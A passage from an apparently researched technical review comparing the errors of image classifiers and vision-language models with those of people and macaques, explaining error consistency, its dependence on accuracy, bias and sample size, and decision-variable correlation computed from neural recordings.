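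The other 30 models that beat people's accuracy had a lower κ than the average pair of people. Accuracy poorly predicted which models would err like people, and the rankings by accuracy and by κ had a correlation of only 0.38. Newer versions did not always have a higher κ, either. Claude Opus 4.7 named three more silhouettes correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but its κ was only 0.329, close to ResNet-50's 0.315. An overseer who had learned where one version fails could not safely assume that the next would fail in the same places.

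This is good evidence that a current vision-language model can match people's errors on silhouettes. But 80 pictures is a small sample, and silhouettes are a favourable case because they were among the five kinds of picture on which κ rose with accuracy in 2021. Models that match people on silhouettes might still differ from them on rotated or noisy pictures, where κ did not rise with accuracy.

Results were less favourable when Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, gave models six tests of reading charts. They correlated the share of people who answered each question correctly with the models' results. Every model fell far short of the noise ceiling on every test. GPT-4V came closest when the analysis included questions to which a model gave only invalid answers, but it is now an old model.

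As models improve, they may make too few errors to compare. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, asked nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe 200 scenes, half of them film stills of complicated social situations. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, wrote descriptions about as accurate as the best human ones. They had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects.

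Murlidaran and Eckstein then covered about a third of each scene with a black patch, in three positions, and measured how much each patch changed the descriptions. In some scenes, the patch that most changed a model's description was not the one that most changed people's descriptions. The models describe these scenes correctly, so error consistency could not have revealed this difference. A model can therefore give good answers without using the evidence an overseer would expect.

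### Scores pooled over many people

Error consistency compares individuals, but researchers can also pool many people's answers to each picture before comparing them. Rajalingham and colleagues did this in 2018, using millions of trials to compare people, macaques and six kinds of network. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes the task. An altered picture of an object, such as a zebra, appeared for 100 milliseconds. Two clear pictures then appeared side by side, perhaps a zebra and a dromedary, and the observer chose the one that matched.

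Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) scored networks the same way in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*. Their human data came from 1,472 people and 2,400 pictures of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. For each network, they used 2,160 of the pictures to fit a readout that gives a probability for each of 24 objects. To imitate a choice between two objects, they divided the probability of the right one by the sum of both. For example, if a picture shows a car and the readout gives 0.3 for car and 0.1 for boat, the predicted probability of choosing the car is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The behavioural score is the correlation between these predictions and people's choices, with performance expressed as d′, so a network that makes no errors cannot get a perfect score, because people make some.

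Rajalingham and colleagues corrected their correlations for noise in both sets of answers, with a formula that *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) reproduces:

corrected consistency = r(model, people) / √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

The two correlations under the square root are split-half correlations, like those used to estimate a noise ceiling. If both are 0.9 and the raw correlation between model and people is 0.54, the corrected correlation is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

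Pooling can make observers look much more alike than κ does. Suppose that half the pictures are easy, so that 90 per cent of people get them right, that half are hard, so that 60 per cent do, and that who fails on each picture is random. Two large groups would then have almost identical scores for every picture, and the correlation between the groups would be close to 1. Two individuals would each be right 75 per cent of the time, so their accuracy alone would lead us to expect agreement on 62.5 per cent of the pictures. They would actually agree on 82 per cent of the easy pictures and 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 67 per cent overall, which gives a κ of only 0.12. A pooled correlation of 0.7 and a κ of 0.3 could therefore describe the same observers.

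Even by the pooled measure, Rajalingham and colleagues found that the networks "significantly diverged from primate behavior", whereas monkeys came close to people. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* (2022) compared marmosets, macaques and people on the same 400 images. The scores for individual images correlated at 0.77 between macaques and people, 0.73 between marmosets and people, and 0.80 between the two monkeys. The correlation between people tested in two different set-ups was 0.90, so the monkeys agreed with people only moderately less than another group of people would.

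These results give some support to Majaj and colleagues' assumption that macaques and people perform alike. Pictures that are hard for macaques as a group tend to be hard for people as a group, but the results don't show that one monkey fails on the same pictures as another monkey or a particular person.

### How monkeys sort pictures

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether monkeys could group different objects together, which matching a zebra to a zebra doesn't require. Three macaques dragged pictures on a touchscreen into one of two boxes and got juice when they chose correctly. They had to work out the sorting rule, such as animate versus inanimate, from these rewards alone. They learned each of the first six rules within a few days and then applied it to pictures they had never seen.

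Memorizing the pictures would not explain this. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (2026), a commentary on the study, highlights a control in which the researchers assigned pictures or kinds of object to the two boxes at random. The monkeys learned these arbitrary groupings more slowly and generalized poorly. They also failed to generalize a rule that separated Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people found easy. The commentary suggests that this rule requires cultural knowledge as well as vision.

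People made almost no errors on the first six rules, so Zhang and colleagues could not compare human errors with the monkeys'. Instead, they combined accuracy and reaction time into a single measure of how easily an observer sorted each picture. On this measure, the correlation between monkeys and people ranged from 0.30 to 0.43, depending on the rule. These correlations are well below those for matching objects, but the measures differed as well as the tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much the task itself matters.

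When the researchers pooled performance on new pictures across all the rules, the monkeys most resembled networks trained on pictures alone. People were closer to networks trained to match pictures with text, including CLIP, the model with the highest κ in 2021. If this difference is real, a network's choices could become more like people's but less like monkeys'. Language may not be the cause, because CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as the networks trained on ImageNet.

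## How accuracy, bias and sample size distort error consistency

Error consistency (κ) corrects for the agreement expected by chance from two observers' accuracies, but it still depends on accuracy. A large gap in accuracy keeps κ low, however similar the observers are otherwise. If both favour the same answers, κ can rise, and a small set of pictures makes the estimate of κ uncertain. These effects bear on how much the 2020 and 2021 comparisons of networks with people can show.

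### Unequal accuracy

Suppose a person names 90 pictures out of 100 correctly and a classifier names 60. They must disagree on at least 30 pictures, because the person has 30 more right answers. Their agreement therefore cannot exceed 0.70. Accuracy alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so

highest κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

The classifier reaches a κ of 0.29 with this person only if it fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. To get a higher κ, it would have to become more accurate.

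Qian and colleagues derived a limit that depends only on the gap in accuracy, d. Observed agreement cannot exceed 1 − d. Expected agreement is lowest when the two accuracies lie equally far above and below 0.5, where it equals (1 − d²)/2. Putting both values into the formula for κ gives

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For an accuracy gap of 0.3, the limit is 0.49/1.09, or 0.45. Only observers with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.35 could reach that value. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the limit is 0.29. The general formula is useful for a quick check, but calculating the limit from the two accuracies gives a tighter one.

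On the 2020 edge pictures, people averaged 87 per cent and networks 23 per cent, a gap that limits κ to about 0.09. The limit varied widely between pairs. ResNet-50 scored 14 per cent and the most accurate person 96, so their κ could not exceed about 0.01. DenseNet-201 scored 38 per cent and the least accurate person 61, so their κ could have reached 0.56. Two people each scored 93 per cent, so their κ could have reached 1. The near-zero κ between networks and people is therefore very weak evidence about whether the same edge pictures were hard for both.

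Geirhos and colleagues derived limits for κ and noted that it "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". They still concluded from the low κ values that people and networks very likely use different strategies. They may well be right, since observers with the same strategy should have similar accuracies. But on the edge pictures, most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from the accuracies, and κ adds little.

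The limit may also explain part of the better result on silhouettes, where networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher κ with people. People averaged 75 per cent correct on silhouettes. Given that average, the highest possible κ was 0.19 for the weakest network (24 per cent correct) and 0.60 for the strongest (56 per cent). Qian and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the 2021 finding that models trained on more data err more like people. Those models were more accurate on altered pictures, so their highest possible κ was also higher.

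There is no simple fix. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if researchers dropped the kinds of picture on which a model and people differ most in accuracy, each model would face a different test and the scores would no longer be comparable.

### Observers who make few errors

If both observers get everything right, there are no errors to compare and κ is undefined, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

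If only one observer is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. Suppose the other has an accuracy of 0.7. The two agree whenever the second observer is right, so observed agreement is 0.7. Expected agreement is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3, which is also 0.7, so the numerator of κ is 0. The same is true when only one observer gets everything wrong.

κ can also be misleading when a model is nearly perfect. Suppose a person gets 80 pictures out of 100 right and a model gets 99, and the person also misses the one picture the model gets wrong. An overseer who checked the 20 pictures the person missed would catch the model's error, but κ is (0.81 − 0.794)/(1 − 0.794), or about 0.08. A low κ for a very accurate model is therefore not evidence that it makes unexpected errors.

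### Shared bias

A response bias is a tendency to give one answer more often than another, whatever the picture shows. The edge test had 160 pictures, ten for each of 16 categories. Two networks that always answered "clock" would both be right on the ten clocks and wrong on the other 150 pictures. Their κ would be 1, even though neither had used the pictures. A weaker bias has a weaker effect. If both networks guessed at random among the same four categories, κ would be 0.2.

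Qian and colleagues suspected that shared bias had inflated the agreement between networks on the edge pictures. The networks' choices were heavily concentrated in some categories, and many networks had an accuracy not far above the 6 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers compared the original rule, which averaged a network's probabilities over ImageNet subclasses such as breeds of dog, with a linear readout, a logistic regression fitted to the activity in each network's penultimate layer. They fitted it on four-fifths of the pictures and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every picture.

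The fitted readout was more accurate than the averaging rule, spread its choices more evenly over the categories, and gave significantly lower κ between networks. Qian and colleagues conclude that the very high agreement reported in 2020 came from biases in the averaging rule.

They also applied logistic regression to the macaque recordings and to networks shown the same pictures. The average κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the two monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. With this readout, networks agreed with one another about as much as the monkeys did, whereas in the 2020 study they agreed with one another more than people did. Networks still agreed less with the monkeys than with one another. The 2020 study used different pictures and tested people rather than monkeys, so the readout may not explain the whole change.

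Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of bias by simulating two observers that sorted 1,000 samples into ten categories. For each sample, an observer scored the right category 1 and the others 0, added random noise, and chose the category with the highest score. The researchers then gave both observers the same fixed bonus for each category, such as 0.1 for the first, 0.2 for the second and so on. With these bonuses, and before noise, a sample from the first category scores 1.1 for the right answer and 1.0 for the tenth category, so a little noise can produce an error. A sample from the tenth category scores 2.0 for the right answer and at most 0.9 for any other. Both observers therefore fail mostly on the same few categories. As the bonuses grew, accuracy fell and κ rose, while decision-variable correlation, which does not depend on where an observer sets its criterion, stayed the same.

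### Why average the probabilities?

Geirhos and colleagues said in 2021 that they had not fitted a new readout because training one requires choices about the data, the optimizer and its settings, any of which could bias the comparison. In ShuffleNet, one of their networks, the final layer holds more than half of the parameters, so retraining it would replace most of the network.

They also describe averaging as the optimal rule. The 16 categories were equally common in the test, but ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and far fewer subclasses for most other categories. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), an earlier study in the same line of work, summed the probabilities instead. Under that rule, a network that gave every subclass a probability of 0.001 would answer "dog" because dogs have the most subclasses. Averaging removes this advantage by giving each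 category 0.001.

The averaging rule is optimal only if the network's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of 100 dog breeds and a total of 0.06 to three kinds of clock. The averages are 0.009 for dog and 0.02 for clock, so the answer is "clock". That would be reasonable if the probabilities were exactly right, since any one breed is rare in a test where only one picture in 16 shows a dog. But a network's probabilities can be badly wrong on strongly altered pictures. The 2018 study found that with some strong distortions, networks chose only a few categories and became more certain of their answers.

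The 2018 networks showed bias under the summing rule, so averaging is not its only source. The bias nearly disappeared in networks trained on distorted pictures, even on difficult pictures where their accuracy was low. Adding randomness to an ordinary network's answers was a poor substitute for this training. In one test with noisy pictures, adding enough randomness to make ResNet-50's answers as evenly spread as people's reduced its accuracy to below 10 per cent, while people scored 75 per cent.

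The fitted readout also has weaknesses. Each fit uses only 128 of the 160 edge pictures, or about eight per category. With so few examples, the readout's errors may differ between networks by chance, which would lower κ. The readout has also been trained on edge pictures, while the original networks had not.

A shared bias is part of how the networks behave. If two networks both call unfamiliar pictures clocks, they will make the same errors, and an overseer who uses one to check the other will miss them. The high κ from 2020 is informative about this risk as long as the overseer also uses the averaging rule. It is much weaker evidence that the networks extract the same information from a picture, because the same networks agreed less with each other when the fitted readout was used.

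### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues offer a way to interpret κ when a classifier and a person are equally accurate. A hypothetical classifier copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If e is the agreement expected by chance, observed agreement is c + (1 − c)e. Subtracting e leaves c(1 − e), and dividing by 1 − e leaves c, so κ equals c. A κ of 0.3 therefore means that a real classifier agrees with the person as often as if it copied the person's results on 30 per cent of the pictures.

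When accuracies differ, κ also depends on the accuracy p of the observer who supplies the results:

κ = c × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person's accuracy is 0.9 and a classifier's is 0.6. If the classifier copies a share c of the person's results, κ is c × 0.18/0.42, or 0.43c. The classifier can copy at most two-thirds of the results, because copying more would raise its accuracy above 0.6, so κ can be at most 0.29, the same limit as before. If the person copies the classifier instead, κ is 1.14c and the largest possible share is a quarter, which again gives 0.29. A κ of 0.29 could therefore mean copying two-thirds of the results or only a quarter, depending on who copies whom.

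The factor is 1 if the observer who supplies the results is right half the time. For this reason, Klein and colleagues recommend pictures that people get right about 50 per cent of the time. κ then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy, although a large accuracy gap still limits how high κ can be. For example, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time could copy at most a fifth of the results of a person who is right half the time.

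### The margin of error

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in κ with a bootstrap. For a test with 100 pictures, they would draw 100 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and calculate κ for the new sample. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the values.

The person and classifier from the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, had a κ of 0.32 on 100 pictures. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. Halving its width would take four times as many pictures.

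In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, roughly the difference that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 between human–human and human–model κ. The intervals were wider still for observers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and in small samples the bootstrap also gave values of κ that were too low. If an observer makes one error in 40 pictures, about 36 per cent of the bootstrap samples will leave it out, and κ in those samples is 0 or undefined because the observer makes no errors.

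Many studies, including *LAION-C*, have reported κ without such intervals. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues did show the range of κ that independent observers would produce by chance. That range helps to decide whether κ differs from zero, but not whether one model has a higher κ than another.

The choice of people adds more uncertainty. When Athreya and Malladi compared each of their ten people with the other nine, the average κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. A study with only four people could easily get an unusual group, and resampling the images would not reveal this. The two-factor bootstrap in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) can allow for variation among both people and images. The study compared four models with people on a two-category task, using plain agreement instead of κ. Even on images where all the people agreed, the models matched them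 only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time, and every interval included the chance level of 50 per cent, so disagreement among the people can't explain the poor match.

### Which rankings survive?

Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results for 52 models 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of pictures. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Unequal accuracy may still explain part of it, because people's accuracies were closer to one another's than to the models'.

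The order of the models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Training ViT-L on more pictures had lowered its κ from 0.222 to 0.206, for example, but a difference that small could easily be noise. The broad order was fairly stable, however. Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the new ones. τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, so about 94 per cent of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues give 88 per cent, which is τ itself.) A model near the top therefore probably agrees with people more than one near the bottom.

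Checking whether intervals overlap is also a cautious way to compare models. The models all saw the same pictures, so an unusually easy or hard sample can shift their scores together. Calculating the difference between two models' scores in each new sample could therefore distinguish some models whose individual intervals overlap.

Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they match primate neural and behavioural data, includes the same human data. Klein and colleagues examined the 30 models with the highest κ there. CLIP came first again, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. The intervals for these models are less certain than those for the 2021 results because Brain-Score does not store models' answers to individual pictures, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them with their copying model and assume an accuracy for each model.

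Sampling error also weakens the more recent comparison on 80 silhouettes. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average and extends at least 0.1 below the model's κ. If other models have similar margins, GPT-5.4-Pro, at 0.493, may not differ reliably from models somewhat below the human average.

### Designing a better test

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer and suggest using the copying model to simulate an experiment beforehand to see how wide the intervals will be. They want every study to report intervals and significance tests, and every benchmark to report how stable its ranking is.

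They advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75 per cent, and no more than 90. This conflicts somewhat with their preference for pictures that people get right half the time, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard. The higher accuracy does little harm if the models' accuracies are not too different. With people at 75 per cent, the factor that multiplies the copied share is 0.83 for a model at 60 per cent and 1.25 for one at 90.

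Few of the existing picture sets are large enough. In many of the 17 sets from 2021, each person completed more than 1,000 trials, but in most of these sets the trials were split among several levels of distortion, and κ was calculated separately for each level. Only the cue-conflict set had more than 1,000 pictures in a single condition (1,280). On that set, the gap in accuracy between people and the networks of 2020 kept κ low regardless of the number of pictures.

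## Decision-variable correlation: comparing the evidence behind each choice

Error consistency treats all correct answers alike. A person may be certain that a picture shows a boat while a classifier chooses "boat" only narrowly over "chair", yet both count as correct. Decision-variable correlation (DVC) instead compares how strongly each picture pushed each observer towards one answer or the other. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well an observer can distinguish two things, separately from any preference for one answer.

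### Evidence and criterion

In signal detection theory, the observer reduces each picture to a single number, the decision variable, and compares it with a criterion. Suppose the task is to tell boats from chairs, and the observer answers "boat" when the number is above 0. The values average 1 for boats and −1 for chairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. They vary partly because some boats look less like boats than others, and partly because, as *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* explains, the same stimulus gives different values on different trials. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, so here d′ is 2. If the values follow normal curves, the observer correctly identifies about 84 per cent of the boats and the same percentage of the chairs.

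If the observer lowers the criterion to −1, it will correctly identify about 98 per cent of the boats but only 50 per cent of the chairs. Its d′ is still 2, because the evidence hasn't changed. Landy, in *Signal detection theory*, explains that discriminability and bias can be estimated separately.

Now add a second observer with the same d′. The boats that give the first observer high values may also give the second observer high values, and DVC is the correlation between the two sets of values. If it is 0.5 for boats and 0.5 for chairs, κ still depends on where the two observers put their criteria:

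| Criteria | Accuracy of each | DVC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 84% | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Both at −1, favouring "boat" | 74% | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| One at −1, the other at 1 | 74% | 0.5 | −0.25 |

A researcher who knew only κ might conclude that the observers in the last row see the pictures in opposite ways, although their evidence agrees as closely as it does in the other rows. More generally, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) found in *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity* that κ and similar measures rise with DVC when everything else stays fixed, but also depend on each observer's d′ and criterion and on how common each category is.

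### Inferring the correlation from choices

*Decision-variable correlation* (Sebastian and Geisler, 2018) extends signal detection theory to two observers who do the same task with the same stimuli. The observers can be two people, a person and a model, or one person tested twice. Six quantities describe their joint performance: a d′ and a criterion for each observer, and a decision-variable correlation (DVC) for each of the two categories.

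A researcher can estimate all six from choices alone. Suppose two observers see 1,000 boats and each misses 159, an accuracy of 84 per cent. If their decision variables were unrelated, they would both miss about 25 of the same boats. They would share about 63 misses with a DVC of 0.5, and all 159 with a DVC of 1. A researcher who counted 63 shared misses would therefore infer a DVC of about 0.5, and could estimate the other DVC from the chairs in the same way.

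This calculation assumes that the curves are normal. For each category, the data are four shares that add up to 1: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Three are free to vary, so two categories give six numbers, just enough to determine the six quantities. With one set of pictures and one pair of criteria, no data are left over to test whether the curves are normal.

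Estimating DVC from choices also requires the observers to make errors. If both were right about 98 per cent of the boats, they would both miss about four boats in 1,000 with a DVC of 0.5, and about one in 2,000 with a DVC of 0. A few accidental responses could hide this difference. DVC corrects for accuracy and bias better than κ does, but estimating it from choices reveals little about two observers who are nearly always right.

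Sebastian and Geisler tried the framework on people who had to detect a blurred spot in random visual noise. They report that people's DVCs were about equal to the square root of their efficiency, a measure of how well a person performs compared with an ideal observer that makes the best possible use of the stimulus. This result fits a popular class of models in which a person computes the same decision variable as the ideal observer but with added noise. In these models, an efficiency of 0.25 corresponds to half the ideal d′ and a correlation of 0.5 with the ideal observer.

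Other results counted against many models. DVCs between people, and between two runs by the same person, increased with the spot's contrast and were higher when the spot was present than when it was absent. A model that always adds the same amount of noise to a fixed weighted sum of the pixels would not predict this.

Testing one person twice helps to show why two people disagree. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025) divides each person's decision variable into three parts:

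decision variable = shared response to the stimulus + private response to the stimulus + noise

Each person's private part is the same every time they see the stimulus, but it is unrelated to the other person's. Suppose that in both people the shared part has a variance of 4, and the private part and the noise each have a variance of 2. The correlation between the people is then 4/8, or 0.5. The correlation between two runs by one person is (4 + 2)/8, or 0.75, because only the noise changes between runs. Dividing 0.5 by 0.75 gives 0.67, the share of the variance in each person's response to the stimulus, excluding noise, that the two have in common.

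### From choices to recorded activity

The macaques recorded by Majaj and colleagues made no choices, so Qian and colleagues could not infer their DVC this way. Instead, they decoded decision variables from the recorded activity using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of neural responses that best separates two categories. If two neurons vary independently, each neuron's weight is proportional to the difference between its average responses to the two categories, divided by its variance.

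Suppose one neuron averages 14 spikes per second for boats and 10 for chairs, and another averages 12 for boats and 10 for chairs. Both have a variance of 4, so dividing each difference by the variance, the weights can be 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5. The average boat has a decision variable of 14 + 6 = 20 and the average chair has one of 10 + 5 = 15. A picture that drives the neurons at 13 and 12 spikes per second gets 13 + 6 = 19, which is above the midpoint of 17.5, so it looks more like a boat.

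The researchers do the same for a network and correlate the two sets of decision variables. If four boats score 20, 22, 18 and 20 in the monkey and 3, 4, 3 and 2 in the network, the correlation is 0.5. The correlation doesn't depend on the scales or the criterion.

The researchers calculate the correlation within one category at a time, because pooling categories can make unrelated decisions look correlated. Suppose two observers can both separate boats from chairs with a d′ of 3, but their decision variables are unrelated among the boats and among the chairs. Pooling all the pictures would give a correlation of about 0.69, simply because both observers give boats higher values than chairs, while the correlation within each category would be 0. Eight categories make 28 pairs, with two categories in each, so the final DVC is an average of 56 correlations.

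Very large layers cause another problem. When a representation has many more dimensions than there are pictures, many weighted sums separate the categories about equally well, and which one the analysis finds may be almost random. Two copies of the same representation, each with a little noise, could then appear to disagree. Qian and colleagues therefore first reduced every representation to 25 principal components, the directions along which its responses vary most.

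That step keeps the largest differences between pictures, not necessarily the most useful ones. Qian and colleagues found that the 25 components still separated every pair of categories well in the monkeys and networks, and that accuracy on all eight categories levelled off early as they added more components. The components therefore held enough information for the task, but a network's own final layer might also rely on small differences that they miss.

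### Correcting for noise

Noise in two decision variables lowers the correlation between them. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues randomly split each monkey's neurons into two halves and each network's units into two halves, and calculated a decision variable from each half. For observers A and B this gives four correlations between observers (A1 with B1, A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2) and one correlation within each observer. Then

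corrected DVC = geometric mean of the four cross-correlations / √(r(A1, A2) × r(B1, B2))

Suppose the cross-correlations have a geometric mean of 0.30 and the two halves correlate at 0.60 in a monkey and 0.90 in a network. The denominator is √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.73, so the corrected DVC is about 0.41.

The correction works because noise lowers both parts of the fraction by the same factor. If signal makes up 60 per cent of the variance in each half of A and 90 per cent in each half of B, noise reduces a true correlation of 0.41 to 0.41 × √(0.60 × 0.90), or 0.30. Dividing by the same square root restores the true value. The proof assumes that each half contains the same signal and that the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other.

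The formula can give misleading scores at the extremes. If reliability were 0.05 instead of 0.60, the same cross-correlations would give a DVC of 1.4, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The researchers also take absolute values before calculating the geometric means, so two unrelated observers get a slightly positive score instead of zero. They report that none of their results fell in either range.

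A more serious difficulty is that the correction treats the difference between a network's two halves as noise, but a network of this kind has no noise. It gives the same values every time it receives the same picture, so its halves differ only because their units respond to different things. Suppose 50% of the variance in each half's decision variable is common to both halves, and a monkey's decision variable follows only this common part. The corrected DVC would be 1, but the decision variable averaged over the whole network would correlate with the monkey's at only 0.82.

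The correction is easier to defend for the monkeys than for the networks. Averaging over about 50 viewings has already removed most of the noise from single viewings, so much of the difference between the two halves probably comes from which neurons the electrodes happened to reach. That is a kind of sampling error, because the researchers want to know about the whole area. In a network they have every unit, so there is no sampling error to correct. The correction may inflate the correlation only slightly, since random halves of a layer with thousands of units probably agree closely. Inflation would also make networks look more like monkeys, so it can't explain why they scored low.

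### Monkeys and networks

Qian and colleagues used 100 neurons from each monkey, from V4 and IT combined. The linear readout classified the pictures with an accuracy of 94 per cent from activity in V4 and 92 per cent from activity in IT. These are the main results:

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other, V4 and IT combined | 0.57 |
| One monkey with the other, V4 alone | 0.63 |
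| One monkey with the other, IT alone | 0.41 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarially trained networks, with one another | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 ± 0.05 |

The gap in DVC affects how many errors two observers share. If both are right 84 per cent of the time, with no bias and normally distributed decision variables, a DVC of 0.57 means that about 44 per cent of one observer's errors are also errors for the other. The share falls to 28 per cent with a DVC of 0.29 and 16 per cent with a DVC of 0. An overseer who used one monkey's errors to find a network's would do better than chance, but would still miss most of them.

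The monkeys agreed less in IT than in V4, which is surprising because IT is closer to the choice and Majaj and colleagues found that only IT matched people's pattern of performance. V4 may respond to features of the picture that all monkeys register in the same way, while IT may depend more on what each animal has learned. The recordings can't confirm this explanation, but the result means that the 0.57 baseline partly reflects agreement in V4, which matched human performance poorly. The gap between monkeys and networks doesn't seem to depend on V4, however. *Quantifying the similarity of neural representations using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025), an earlier conference abstract that used IT, also reported that networks generally agreed less with the monkeys than the monkeys did with each other.

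Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower DVC with the monkeys (r = −0.70). The networks ranged from AlexNet and SqueezeNet, with accuracies below 60 per cent, to EfficientNetV2, with 85 per cent. The negative correlation is the opposite of what many researchers expected after the early work on predicting neural responses, in which networks that performed better also matched the brain better.

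The correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself is the cause. The 43 networks belong to 15 families, and members of the same family are much more alike than members of different ones, so there are fewer than 43 independent cases. The most accurate networks also come mainly from a few newer designs, such as ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and Swin, so the trend could result from something else those designs share. The choice of layer might matter too. Qian and colleagues compared the penultimate layer of every network, and in the more accurate networks that layer may be more specialised for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. An earlier layer might resemble V4 and IT more closely. Höfling and colleagues instead used each model's best layer for each region.

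Adversarially trained networks had no higher DVC with the monkeys than ordinary networks did. Adversarial training shows a network pictures with tiny changes chosen to make it fail, and trains it to answer correctly anyway. This might have been expected to help, because people usually don't notice such changes, and a network that ignores them should be more like a person in at least that respect. The adversarially trained networks averaged about 70 per cent accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, against 76 per cent for the 43 ordinary networks. Because lower accuracy generally went with higher DVC, they should have had a slightly higher DVC than the ordinary networks, which makes the result a little worse than the direct comparison suggests.

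These networks became much more like one another, despite their different designs, and less like ordinary networks. A training method can therefore make networks agree without bringing them closer to a brain. But the features that networks share can also go with a closer match to the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 162 models and identified the dimensions that recur across many of them. Models with more of these common dimensions better predicted activity in macaque IT (r = 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). Agreement with other models may be a good sign in a varied collection, but not within a group that all had the same unusual training.

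Training on more data also did not raise DVC. The 13 networks trained this way included CLIP, Noisy Student, six versions of BiT and five networks that Meta trained using hashtags as labels. Their DVC averaged 0.24, compared with 0.29 for ImageNet networks, but each group varied by about 0.05, so the two groups overlap. The evidence that more data doesn't raise DVC is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers DVC.

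Error consistency (κ) on the same recordings showed a similar pattern. It was 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and pairs with a higher DVC tended to have a higher κ. The κ values are lower than the DVC values partly because the two scales differ. For the imaginary observers who are right 84 per cent of the time, a DVC of 0.57 corresponds to a κ of 0.33, and a DVC of 0.29 to a κ of 0.15.

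The researchers did not correct κ for noise, so it is a useful check on the main result. Comparing two monkeys involves two noisy recordings, while comparing a network with a monkey involves only one, so noise should lower κ more between monkeys. Since κ was still higher between monkeys, the noise correction in the main result is unlikely to have created the gap.

### Checking the analysis

Qian and colleagues repeated the main analysis with 10 and 50 components instead of 25. They also tried a rank-based correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, and a version of the discriminant analysis that is more stable with few pictures. The negative relationship between ImageNet accuracy and DVC remained in every case.

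The DVC between the monkeys was also almost the same with two other linear readouts, logistic regression and a support vector machine. Nonlinear readouts gave significantly lower values. The researchers suspect that these more flexible readouts overfit, learning accidental details of each recording. That is plausible with only 400 pictures per category, but it leaves open whether two monkeys would agree more or less under a nonlinear rule that the brain uses.

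They then repeated the comparison with recordings that Bashivan and colleagues had made in 2019. Only one of the three monkeys had enough recorded neurons, with 168 pooled over four sessions. Between this monkey and a representative sample of 15 ImageNet networks, DVC on natural pictures again fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.84. The trend is therefore unlikely to depend on the two original monkeys or on their artificial pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds. But with only one usable animal, the researchers couldn't use this second dataset to test whether monkeys agree with one another more than with networks.

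As a final check, the researchers tested how much of the agreement might come from very simple features by treating the raw pixels as an observer. A linear readout of the pixels separated pairs of categories with 70 per cent accuracy, and for chairs and cars its weights formed visible silhouettes of the two objects. The DVC between the pixels and each monkey was 0.15 for one and 0.20 for the other.

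Qian and colleagues suggest that part of the measured DVC may therefore come from the simplicity of the pictures. That part is probably small. If two monkeys agreed only because each partly followed the pixel readout, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with that readout, 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, but the measured correlation was 0.57. More complex features that don't require recognising the object, such as how strongly it stands out from its background, could account for more.

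### Decoded evidence and real decisions

The monkeys made no choices, so their "decision variable" is the output of a rule that the researchers selected. Qian and colleagues therefore call DVC, in this form, a measure of representational similarity. In their earlier abstract, they describe it as similarity in "implied behavior under a linear readout".

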